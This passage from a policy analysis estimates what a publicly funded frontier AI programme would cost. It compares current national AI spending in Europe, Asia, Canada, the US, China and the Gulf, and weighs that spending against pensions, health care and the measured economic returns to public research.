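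Alvey got companies and universities to work together, often for the first time. But it paid only for early research, and the companies lacked the money or the interest to turn the results into products. A committee recommended a much larger successor in 1986, but the government agreed to only a small part of it. Britain's largest computer maker, ICL, came under Japanese control in 1990.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran Strategic Computing with more freedom to change course. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell the programme's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA had promised Congress specific machines, including a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield, because it was easier to win support for those than for general research. The vehicle made only slow trips under controlled conditions. In the late 1980s a new manager cut much of the AI research and moved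 money towards parallel computing. Cohen criticised other programmes for failing to make this kind of correction. However, some of the research DARPA abandoned might have proved useful later.

A modern programme would avoid Japan's mistake with hardware because it would buy the same Nvidia chips as other developers, but it could repeat the mistake with its models. Juijn and colleagues hope for a better technical approach, which would help only if existing methods did not overtake it within a few years. Steady funding did not prevent the Fifth Generation project from failing, because its researchers used the money to keep working towards a design that customers no longer needed.

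### Allowing for overruns

The most systematic evidence on costs comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at Oxford and Copenhagen, who has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. He reports in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, that only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their deadline. Only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. The average overrun after inflation varies widely by type:

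- 1 per cent for solar power
- 16 per cent for roads
- 60 per cent for aerospace
- 73 per cent for information technology
- 120 per cent for nuclear power
- 157 per cent for the Olympic Games

The average for information technology hides an unusual pattern. About 18 per cent of these projects went over budget by at least half, and those had an average overrun of 447 per cent. For the overall average to be 73 per cent, the other 82 per cent must have finished about 9 per cent under budget. Applied to the lower budget, this gives:

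| | Chance | Cost of a $12 billion plan |
|---|---|---|
| Large overrun | 18% | $66 billion |
| Everything else | 82% | $11 billion |
| Average | | $21 billion |

A finance ministry that added 73 per cent to every budget to be safe would therefore set aside far too much for most projects and far too little for those that overrun badly. It would do better to plan for costs starting to rise sharply, for instance by releasing money in stages.

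If parliament fixed the budget at $12 billion a year, an average overrun would delay the programme. It would complete only 58 per cent of the planned work each year, so a two-year effort would take about three and a half years. By then, if prices grew 1.9-fold a year, a leading cluster would cost about two and a half times as much as the one the planners had aimed for.

Most of the information technology projects behind these figures are business and government software systems, which resemble AI development only loosely. Buying chips is more predictable than building such systems, while research is probably less so. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have also objected that Flyvbjerg exaggerates transport overruns by measuring from early estimates, made before planners have settled what they will build. This is less of a problem for a ministry, because parliaments vote on early estimates.

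To allow for uncertainty, NASA's administrator, James Webb, added a large margin to his engineers' estimate in 1961 and told Congress that the Moon landing would cost about $20 billion. The final cost was $25.8 billion, 29 per cent more, which was a good result for such a new technology. The first estimate for the Super Collider was closer to what physicists hoped it would cost, and its managers had to keep returning to Congress with higher estimates.

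### Famous cases and private rivals

These cases are too few to give reliable odds, and people remember them because they succeeded or failed spectacularly. A fair sample would include programmes that governments quietly merged, shrank or never started. It would also include more from outside the United States, where Congress can cancel a project more easily than most parliaments can overrule their governments.

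No project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo had to compete with private companies that outspent the state. Those two projects had other governments as rivals and the US government as their only customer. Airbus competed with a larger private company, but in an industry where a design lasts for decades. The computing programmes competed with companies that had much bigger research budgets and determined how quickly the technology advanced.

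Private capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about eight times the upper budget, and roughly four times what the United States would spend if it gave AI the share of GDP that NASA received at its peak. No company was trying to send people to the Moon when NASA more than tripled its staff, to nearly 35,000, between 1960 and 1964. A public AI programme, by contrast, would have to recruit from companies that can outbid it, and buy chips from a manufacturer whose best customers are those same companies.

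## Public AI programmes now running

No government owned a frontier AI developer in December 2026, but many were paying for things one needs, such as computers, research grants or shares in a local company. The table shows the average yearly funding for each of the main programmes and compares it with the lower budget of $12 billion.

| Programme | Public money per year | Share of lower budget | Who owns the result | What exists so far |
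|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | $1 billion | 8% | Public bodies own the computers, users own their models | 19 centres, some still being equipped |
| EU gigafactories | $1.4 billion, mostly not yet approved | 12% | Private consortia | Nothing |
| European Future AI Initiative | $0.2 billion in computing time, under study | 2% | A consortium of states | Nothing |
| South Korea (2027) | $7.4 billion | 62% | Mostly companies | Several open models |
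| Japan (2026) | $2.5 billion | 21% | Mostly companies | Several Japanese-language models |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | up to $1.2 billion, once | 10% | Cohere | Cohere's models |
| Britain | $0.9 billion | 8% | The state owns the computers, companies own their products | One large AI computer |
| India | $0.1 billion | 1% | Mostly companies | Three small models in November |
| Switzerland | $0.02 billion | 0.2% | Public universities | One open model |
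| US Genesis Mission | $0.3 billion | 3% | National laboratories and partner companies | Shared computers and data |
| China (2025) | up to $56 billion | up to 470% | Mostly private companies | Models not far behind the frontier |

The euro figures use $1.14 to the euro, the rate in the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Several rows are rough estimates because governments announce multi-year totals and often count the same money twice.

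Excluding the United States and China, the spending in the table adds up to nearly $15 billion a year. Together, the middle powers already spend more on AI than the lower budget, but they divide the money among dozens of computers, companies and research projects.

### How much of Europe's €200 billion is public

In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Science|Business (2025) reported that private investors had pledged €150 billion of this. The other €50 billion was public money over five years, an average of €10 billion a year, or 95 per cent of the lower budget.

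Very little of the €50 billion was new money. The Commission's first contribution would come from existing research and digital programmes, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). DigitalEurope, an industry association, complained that none of the €50 billion was new. The total also covers helping businesses to use AI, which is different from building a frontier model.

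The oldest part of the plan is the AI Factories, which are public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and small companies use them. The Commission valued them at €10 billion and called this the largest public investment in AI in the world. But EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, gave a figure of €2.6 billion for 19 sites in 16 countries in its slides for bidders. The larger figure probably includes most of what Europe has spent on supercomputers since 2021. The smaller figure fits better with the original call for sites, in which, according to EUbusiness, the EU offered close to €1 billion and member states had to match it. Spread over three years, €2.6 billion is about $1 billion a year.

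This money has paid for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. It is among the world's ten most powerful, and a second European machine of that class will arrive in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Many scientific teams share JUPITER's 24,000 or so Nvidia chips, whereas the plan in *CERN for AI* called for 400,000 chips for one institution.

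The EU's largest regular AI spending is on research grants. In late 2025 the Commission planned to double the AI spending of Horizon Europe, its research programme, to more than €3 billion a year, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). That would be over a quarter of the lower budget, but the money is spread across thousands of separate projects at universities and companies.

### The gigafactories

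The gigafactories are the part of InvestAI closest to frontier scale. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the capacity of the largest data centres in the EU today. Seven sites would have at least 700,000 between them, compared with 3 million in Leicht's plan. The chips would still come from America, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

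In 2025 the Commission wanted a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories. The July 2026 call for bids offered up to €10 billion for as many as seven. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* treats this as a halving of the public investment, but the cut may be smaller because the original fund might have included some private money.

Half of the €10 billion would come from the EU and half from national governments. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU payment for each site, which depends on its size and on the phase of construction. For four smaller sites and three larger ones, the payments are:

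- First phase: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion
- Second phase: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

Only the first €1 billion is available now. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not agreed. Six of them, including Germany, the Netherlands and Finland, said in the autumn that a proposal to cut the draft budget by €159 billion did not go far enough, according to UNN's *EU plans for AI chips and the Arctic paralyzed by budget deadlock* (2026). The full €10 billion, spread over eight years, would come to about $1.4 billion a year.

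Under the rules in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), companies rather than governments build and run the gigafactories, and the EU and member states buy computing time from them. Public bodies may join a consortium, as the Spanish and Catalan governments have done alongside Telefónica and Banco Santander. But buying computing time gives governments no say over which models anyone trains there.

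The subsidy is also smaller than it looks. Public funds would cover 34 per cent of the cost of the chips but nothing towards buildings, networks, electricity or staff, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Chips were 41 per cent of the budget in *CERN for AI*, so if the gigafactories had the same mix of costs, public money would pay for about 14 per cent of the total.

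Nearly two years after the announcement, nobody has started building. The deadline for bids has moved from 12 November 2026 to 30 December for the larger sites, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, and to early February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. The winners have up to 18 months after signing contracts to begin operating, so the first gigafactory will probably open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

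Some companies that might build the computing centres doubt they would find enough customers. They told a news site cited by Fakti.bg that very few European companies want to rent computers to train their own models. The tender also requires an even split between training and inference, but they estimate that current demand is 30 per cent training and 70 per cent inference.

Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that the problem is the type of demand more than the amount. It opened a private AI data centre in Munich in February 2026 and sold all the capacity within months, mostly to industrial users, so it is spending another €250 million to expand the site to 20 megawatts. But it is still unsure whether the gigafactory it is considering, which would exceed 100 megawatts, would be profitable, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*.

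Other companies are keener. The French telecoms group Orange belongs to one consortium, and TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026) describes a Nordic and Baltic bid that would spread one gigafactory over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Spreading it out would give each country a site and draw on several power grids, but the gigafactory would be poorly suited to training one very large model because its chips would be hundreds of kilometres apart.

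### A European laboratory owned by states

On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI appears to succeed the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to start in early 2026. They had promised to make that earlier initiative the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, according to the Centre for Future Generations' briefing *Frontier AI initiative*.

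Of the programmes in the table, EFAI is the closest in legal form to a publicly owned developer. A consortium of states will be the laboratory's shareholder, but the laboratory itself will hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time.

However, most of the money is private. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the first phase should raise more than €1 billion, of which companies have promised €800 million over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. The American chipmaker AMD is a founding partner. Governments are considering whether to contribute 100 million hours of chip time a year from public computers.

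EFAI's allowance of 100 million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for a hypothetical training run, it would be worth $225 million a year, or about 2 per cent of the lower budget. If EFAI used a whole year's allowance on one training run, it would have nothing left for experiments. If the chips also ran as efficiently as in the earlier example, that run would use about four times as much computation as training GPT-4 did.

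EFAI aims to study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, all of which private investors consider too far from commercial use. It does not plan to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. Its research agenda resembles the one in *CERN for AI*, at a small fraction of the cost. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, EFAI is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

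The EU is also supporting a large general-purpose model, but a company will lead its development. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes the goal as a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The rules required a private company to lead, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. Domyn (2026) confirmed that the prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the computing time on EuroHPC's supercomputers. That may be enough to train a respectable model once, but hardly enough to keep it near the frontier.

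Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a European network of AI laboratories, accused the Commission of "playing with words" when it compared the gigafactories to CERN. They argued that CERN succeeded because it had a treaty, stable public funding, independence from industry and most of its researchers in one place. They wrote before EFAI's launch, and EFAI would meet only some of these conditions. Several governments support it, but it relies on companies for cash and on separate national decisions for computing time.

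### South Korea and Japan back several companies

South Korea comes closest to the lower budget. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, an article in ZDNet Korea, reports that parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and gave the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI. That is about $7.4 billion, almost a third of the ministry's budget. It is also 0.39 per cent of GDP, nearly the same as Apollo's peak share of the American economy.

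The money covers domestic models, computers and the use of AI in industry, so only part of it would count towards a frontier programme. The part for models funds a competition between companies. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams and offered them chips, data and help with recruiting. Their target was 95 per cent of the performance of the best foreign models, and the ministry planned to eliminate teams in successive rounds. The companies keep control of their models but release them for others to use.

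In January 2026 the ministry removed two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver had broken the rule that the models had to be original by using a ready-made component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The decision is a small counterexample to Cohen and Noll's finding that governments struggle to stop projects, though stopping was easier here because the losing companies had other business and kept what they had built.

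South Korea's target of 95 per cent is a deliberate choice to follow the leaders. The government could pay for more than half of the lower budget without any partner if it put the whole 9.4 trillion won into one developer, but it has decided that spreading AI through shipyards, chip plants and public offices matters at least as much. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist quoted by 김, would go further. He wants ministries to stop competing with Korean start-ups by building their own chatbots, and to buy from the start-ups instead, because they need first customers.

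Japan has taken a similar approach with less money. For the 2026 fiscal year, its industry ministry set aside about ¥387 billion ($2.5 billion) for domestic models, data and AI for robots. It has lent or subsidised computing time for Japanese developers since 2024. The government also planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years to support a new company, led by the technology group SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks, that would train a model with a trillion parameters. The amount of computation, the data and the earlier experiments matter at least as much as a model's size, so a trillion parameters would not necessarily put the model at the frontier.

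Sakana AI, another Japanese start-up, is training its own model from scratch after years of adapting and combining foreign ones. It wants to sell to manufacturers and the armed forces.

### Canada's shares and guarantees

Canada's government is one of the few to buy a large stake in a domestic developer. Its 2026 budget, published in November, includes an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion) in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) notes that Cohere is due to create at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs by 2030 in connection with the investment.

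The full US$1.2 billion would probably not give Canada control of Cohere. Investors valued the company at about $7 billion in September 2025. At that price, the money would have bought about 15 per cent of the company in new shares, and the stake would be smaller if the price has risen since. The funding also would not put Cohere at the frontier, because even if paid all at once it is only a tenth of the lower budget. It does give the government a domestic supplier, and Canadian officials already use Cohere's models.

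Canada also wants to give its AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing. Private companies would build the data centres, and the government would make it easier for them to borrow by promising to buy unsold capacity or cover some of the investors' losses. At Nvidia's upper estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 500 megawatts would cost about $25 billion, or $5 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. If the government had to pay for a fifth of the capacity, it would owe $1 billion a year. It might pay nothing if customers bought all of it.

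The guarantees cost little as long as demand holds up, but the government would have to pay out in the same slump that reduced its tax revenue. Their details are still to come. Canada launched a national AI strategy with C$2.7 billion in June. It has joined Germany in funding LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that works on safe AI, with C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany.

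### India has not spent its budget

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with 10,372 crore rupees over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about $1.1 billion in total. The government has spent far less than that pace requires, according to budget documents cited by Financial Express:

| Fiscal year | Original budget (crore rupees) | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | not given | 19 spent |
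| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 after revision |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even if the government spends everything it has budgeted for 2026–27, it will have used less than 18 per cent of the money after three of the five years.

The mission does not currently lack chips. It pays private data centres to rent them out at a discount, and had more than 45,000 available by June 2026. An analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, cited by Financial Express, found nearly 80 per cent of them unused. By the end of July the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours of subsidised use, which 45,000 chips could deliver in nine days. Few Indian start-ups train models, and large Indian IT companies prefer foreign cloud services.

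In November 2026 the government presented three models from the programme. The largest, EKA-1, came from a Bangalore start-up called Socket AI and has 26 billion parameters. Socket AI trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard rule of thumb gives the computation:

6 × 26 billion parameters × 7.5 trillion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. On the earlier assumptions about chips, the final run would cost around $3 million. The other two models are much smaller, and a company called ZenteiQ trained them on Google's chips.

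These models may be useful on computers with no internet connection, which is one of the government's stated purposes for them. They are little evidence of whether India could build a frontier model, since it has not tried. They do show that once a budget is approved, a programme still needs teams that can use the money.

### Britain cancelled its largest computer and then revived it

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh for Britain's first exascale computer, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second. The following summer Labour won the election and, within a month, cancelled the £800 million for the computer and another £500 million for AI computing. Ministers argued that their predecessors had promised the money without setting it aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

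In June 2025 the same Labour government revived the project with up to £750 million. By then it had adopted a plan to increase Britain's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The project had been halted for about ten months. At the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues assume, the price of a leading cluster would have risen by about 70 per cent in that time.

The computer was an ordinary scientific investment with support from researchers in both parties, yet it was cancelled after its first change of government. This makes the risk of cancellation much more concrete for a British programme, which even on the lower budget would spend eleven times the computer's total cost every year.

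Britain has one large public machine for AI, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The government plans to spend roughly £2.75 billion on AI over four years, or $0.9 billion a year, including the cost of a computer in Edinburgh.

These plans include a £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which invests in British companies and gives them computing time. A related scheme, which may spend up to £180 million, makes the government an early customer. It awarded its first two contracts, worth £5.1 million together, to Arondite and Doubleword in December 2026. Arondite makes defence software, and Doubleword wants to halve the cost of running open models on British computers. The companies keep the intellectual property, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026).

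The Doubleword contract suits a government that expects to use models from elsewhere. It would also give ministries a backup if the US government blocked access to American models.

### Public institutions that do build models

Switzerland has a finished, publicly owned model called Apertus. The federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the data, code and training method along with the model.

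The final run took about 6 million chip-hours, worth about $13 million at $2.25 each. The universities' governing board also set aside 20 million francs for the wider research programme from 2025 to 2028. Switzerland could do this cheaply because it already owned the Alps computer and already employed most of the researchers.

Apertus performed roughly as well as good open models from a year earlier, which put it well behind the frontier. It is useful to researchers and to organisations that must know what data a model was trained on. It shows that a small public body can complete a large training run on a tiny budget, but Apertus used only about a third as much computation as GPT-4, which was more than two years old when Apertus was released.

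The United States has the strongest public laboratories but has not asked them to compete with OpenAI. In November 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect the computers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in a programme called the Genesis Mission. The following month, the department announced about $320 million for it. The department wants to train specialised models and use AI agents to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials.

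Companies are central to this plan too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia were among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle agreed to help build a machine with 100,000 chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. A government has little reason to pay for another model when it can already buy the best ones and give orders to their developers.

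### China spends more and mostly owns something else

China's government has fewer obstacles to spending than a European one. It faces no competitive elections, it controls the country's largest banks, and its deficit targets exclude much of what state companies and local governments borrow. Bank of America analysts estimated in 2025 that the Chinese state would provide up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of that year's capital spending on AI. That is nearly five times the lower budget and almost half of the upper one.

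The money goes through several bodies, whose totals overlap:

- The third phase of the national chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors, mainly for making chips.
- A national fund for AI companies started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion).
- The Bank of China, a state bank, promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years. Science|Business put this at about €130 billion, or some $30 billion a year, but much of it will be loans that borrowers must repay.
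- Cities and provinces build data centres, subsidise computing time and buy shares. Funds owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Z.ai in 2025.

Most of China's leading AI developers are still privately owned. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled both. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, and venture capital funded the early growth of Moonshot and MiniMax. State-owned companies such as China Telecom have also trained large models, but rivals are not worried about them.

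The Chinese state can exert control over the country's AI companies without owning them. It has taken 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of several internet groups, which can come with a board seat, and regulators must approve chatbots before the public can use them. Although the state has very large sums to invest, it has preferred to pay for chips and data centres and leave the models to competing companies.

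Those have also been the hardest things to buy. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been funding. China's spending on its own chip industry is largely an attempt to get round that ban. The country has state banks, a huge supply of engineers and its own chipmakers, and still cannot buy enough computing power, so European governments should not assume that a larger budget would be enough. European countries can at least buy from Nvidia for now, which Chinese companies mostly cannot.

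### The Gulf states have money but depend on American chips

The governments of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia own some of the world's largest investment funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has more than $900 billion in assets, almost twice the cost of Leicht's four-year plan. Much of that is in property, local companies and unfinished building projects, so the fund could not easily sell half of it to buy chips. But the lower budget would take little more than 1 per cent of its assets each year.

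Abu Dhabi has come closer than any other government to owning a leading developer. Its Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre, trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 rented chips and released it in September 2023. The model briefly topped a well-known ranking of open models, but the best closed models were already well ahead, and newer open models from American and Chinese companies soon overtook it. The institute then concentrated on much smaller models, although Abu Dhabi could easily have paid for a larger successor.

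Since then, Abu Dhabi has put far more money into American companies and data centres. Its investment company MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The emirate's largest current project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing site that the local company G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. The UAE will have the buildings and some of the computing capacity, but OpenAI will keep its models.

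Saudi Arabia founded Humain, a state-owned AI company, in May 2025. Humain has an Arabic model and plans several gigawatts of data centres, but it too has looked abroad for frontier models and invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026.

Both countries need American permission for their chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. At the chip price in *CERN for AI*, 35,000 chips cost about $1.3 billion, or 11 per cent of the lower budget. Either state could have paid for ten times as many, but the licences limited what they could buy.

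The Gulf states have few researchers of their own and must hire from abroad. Whether they can depends partly on money, but none of them has tried to hire a team on the scale of Leicht's plan.

### Whether governments cannot pay or choose not to

EU members, Britain, Switzerland and the United States own research computers. South Korea, Japan and India mostly subsidise private developers, and Canada buys shares in one. China and the Gulf states do both on a larger scale. The publicly owned developers, in Switzerland and Abu Dhabi, have built models well behind the frontier, and EFAI has not yet opened.

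One explanation is that governments cannot pay, and Europe's record fits this well. The gigafactories lost up to half of their public funding before anyone submitted a bid, and most of the rest depends on an EU budget that governments are trying to cut. Germany, the Netherlands and Finland helped found EFAI while demanding deeper cuts to that budget. Britain cancelled a computer that would have cost a small fraction of a frontier programme. Canada chose to offer guarantees, which cost nothing at first, instead of building data centres itself.

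But the same governments have found larger sums for other purposes, and South Korea is already spending the equivalent of 62 per cent of the lower budget through a single ministry. India could not spend even the small amount it had approved. A lack of money is especially hard to blame in Singapore, which usually runs a budget surplus and whose state fund GIC helped to lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. Yet according to 김, an official from its economic development agency told an audience in Seoul in November that the country was not a suitable place to develop frontier models. Singapore prefers to attract foreign AI companies and let them test their products there.

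At the lower budget, the evidence suggests that governments could pay for a frontier programme but choose not to. The middle powers together spend more than $12 billion a year on AI, and could fund one developer if they gave up some of their separate projects. Each would have to tell its companies and universities that the money was going to a laboratory that might be in another country. A finance minister could also reasonably conclude that better hospital software or cheaper computing time for start-ups is worth more than a model that American companies may soon surpass.

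It is much more plausible that governments could not afford the upper budget of $125 billion. The middle powers' programmes together come to about 12 per cent of that sum, and more than half of their total is South Korea's. China may have spent nearly half of the upper budget in 2025, but it spread the money across an entire industry. No government has yet asked its parliament for such a sum for AI, so it is unknown whether one would approve it. AI companies have also made the question less urgent, because for most of 2026 anyone in Berlin or Seoul could rent a frontier model for a few dollars.

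## What public money returns elsewhere

The opportunity cost of a public AI programme is the value of the best other use of the same money. Pensions, health care and transport are the obvious alternatives because they are large and voters notice them. Economists have measured the returns on several kinds of public spending and found the highest in research and programmes for poor children.

### Pensions, health and transport

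The table compares the two AI budgets with what governments spend in a year. The spending figures are rounded from official accounts and budget plans for 2025 and 2026.

| | Yearly spending | Lower budget as a share | Upper budget as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | $1.7 trillion | 0.7% | 7% |
| US federal health programmes | $1.9 trillion | 0.6% | 7% |
| US federal transport | $150 billion | 8% | 83% |
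| British state pension | £150 billion | 6% | 62% |
| Health in England | £225 billion | 4% | 41% |
| British transport | £50 billion | 18% | 185% |
| German public pensions | €420 billion | 2.5% | 26% |
| German public health insurance | €350 billion | 3% | 31% |
| German federal transport | €50 billion | 21% | 217% |

If Britain paid for the lower budget by cutting the state pension, each of its roughly 13 million pensioners would lose about £680 a year. The loss would be about €500 in Germany and $170 in the United States. For the upper budget, each pensioner would lose £7,100 in Britain, €5,200 in Germany and $1,800 in the United States. If Germany paid only its share of the upper budget in Leicht's coalition, each German pensioner would still lose about €1,000.

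The lower budget could instead employ nearly 150,000 nurses in England at £60,000 each, if the health service could recruit that many. Two years of that budget would almost pay for another Elizabeth line, the railway under London that cost about £19 billion.

Much of the money that governments will have in future is already needed to support ageing populations. Social Security's reserves will run out in the early 2030s, and the law would then cut benefits by roughly a quarter. To prevent this, Congress would have to find about $400 billion a year at today's level of spending, more than three times the upper budget. In Britain, the OBR expected in 2025 that the state pension would grow from about 5 per cent of GDP to 7.7 per cent by the early 2070s. That increase is nearly as large as the upper budget, which is 2.9 per cent of British GDP. A German law of December 2025 keeps pensions at 48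 per cent of average wages until 2031. Ministers expected it to cost the federal budget about €11 billion in that year, slightly more than the lower budget of €10.4 billion.

Governments rarely cut pensions to pay for something new, because pensioners vote. They are more willing to cut research, so the money for an AI programme could easily come from other scientists' funding. Research accounted for more than a quarter of the cuts in the last three large American deficit reductions, according to ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025), a think tank's summary of work by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens. The lower budget for an AI programme equals 13 per cent of what the US government spent on nondefence research in 2024, and about 40 per cent of Britain's planned public research spending.

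### What research returns

It is hard to tell whether public research makes an economy more productive. Congress might fund more research when the economy is doing well, so research and productivity could rise together even if the research had no effect on productivity.

To get round this, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every major change in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. They set aside the changes that economic conditions might have caused and kept those with other causes, such as the space race. They then tracked productivity, meaning how much companies produce from a given amount of labour and equipment, for 15 years after each remaining change.

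After an increase in nondefence research, productivity rose slowly, and the effect became clear only after eight years. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1 per cent more accumulated public research raises output by about 0.11 per cent. Accumulated public research is worth about 6 per cent of GDP, so the yearly return on each dollar is:

0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ $1.80

Their different methods gave returns of 140 to 210 per cent a year. Research goes out of date, however, and they assumed that it loses 16 per cent of its value each year. They also discounted future gains by 7 per cent a year. With their preferred return of 171 per cent, a dollar of research is worth this much extra GDP in total:

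$1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43

This high return is an average over more than 70 years, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that future returns may differ. The estimates are also less certain when data from the late 1950s and early 1960s are excluded. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether defence research raised or lowered productivity.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has examined a plan to spend an extra $30 billion a year, two and a half times the lower budget, on nondefence research for ten years. CBO's *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects the Economy* (2025) estimated that each dollar would add $7.60 to GDP over 30 years if Congress paid for the research by cutting other spending. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, CBO economists Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) roughly halved that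 estimate to $3.82, or $3.57 if the government borrowed the money.

The new figure of $3.82 is the average of two considerably different estimates. One method traces the effect of total research spending on productivity, relying heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens, and gives $5.41. The other counts the researchers and equipment the money pays for, estimates what each contributes, and gives $2.24.

The gains are also slow. Campbell and colleagues expect each dollar to add only 35 to 48 cents to GDP in the first ten years. If the lower budget earned the same return as average research, ten years of spending would add roughly $340 billion to GDP over 30 years, with at most about $40 billion of that in the first decade.

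Economists disagree about whether research pays for itself. Fieldhouse and Mertens think it does as long as the government collects at least 9 cents in tax from each extra dollar of GDP, and the government easily collects that much. Campbell and colleagues found that each dollar of research adds 11 cents to the deficit over 30 years if Congress cuts other spending to pay for it, and $2.32 if it borrows. The main reason is that faster growth and more borrowing both raise interest rates, so the government also pays more on its existing debt. Fieldhouse and Mertens leave this out of their calculation. A heavily indebted government should not count on research to cover its own cost, even when it helps the economy.

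### The space race

A frontier AI programme would look more like NASA in the 1960s than like ordinary university grants. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) studies what NASA's spending did for American manufacturing. According to the American Economic Association, the paper uses declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties already specialised in technology useful for space before the space race began. It then compares places that received a windfall of NASA contracts with similar places that did not, from 1947 to 1992.

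Output, employment and investment grew in the space-related industries that won contracts, but the wider local and national effects were modest. Shawn Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were much narrower than people assume.

This can be consistent with Fieldhouse and Mertens' findings, even though NASA received most of the extra money after the budget increases they studied. Kantor and Whalley looked at manufacturing, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens looked at productivity across all business, where ideas from one industry can help another. Fieldhouse and Mertens also got almost the same estimate, though a less certain one, when they removed NASA from their main calculation. So public research may have high returns on average even if the Moon landings weren't a particularly good way to get them.

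### Drawing in private money or driving it out

Public research can encourage companies to do more of their own, which economists call crowding in. A state laboratory might train engineers whom companies later hire, or pay for equipment that makes a private project worthwhile. The opposite effect, crowding out, happens when companies do less research because the government has hired the people they need.

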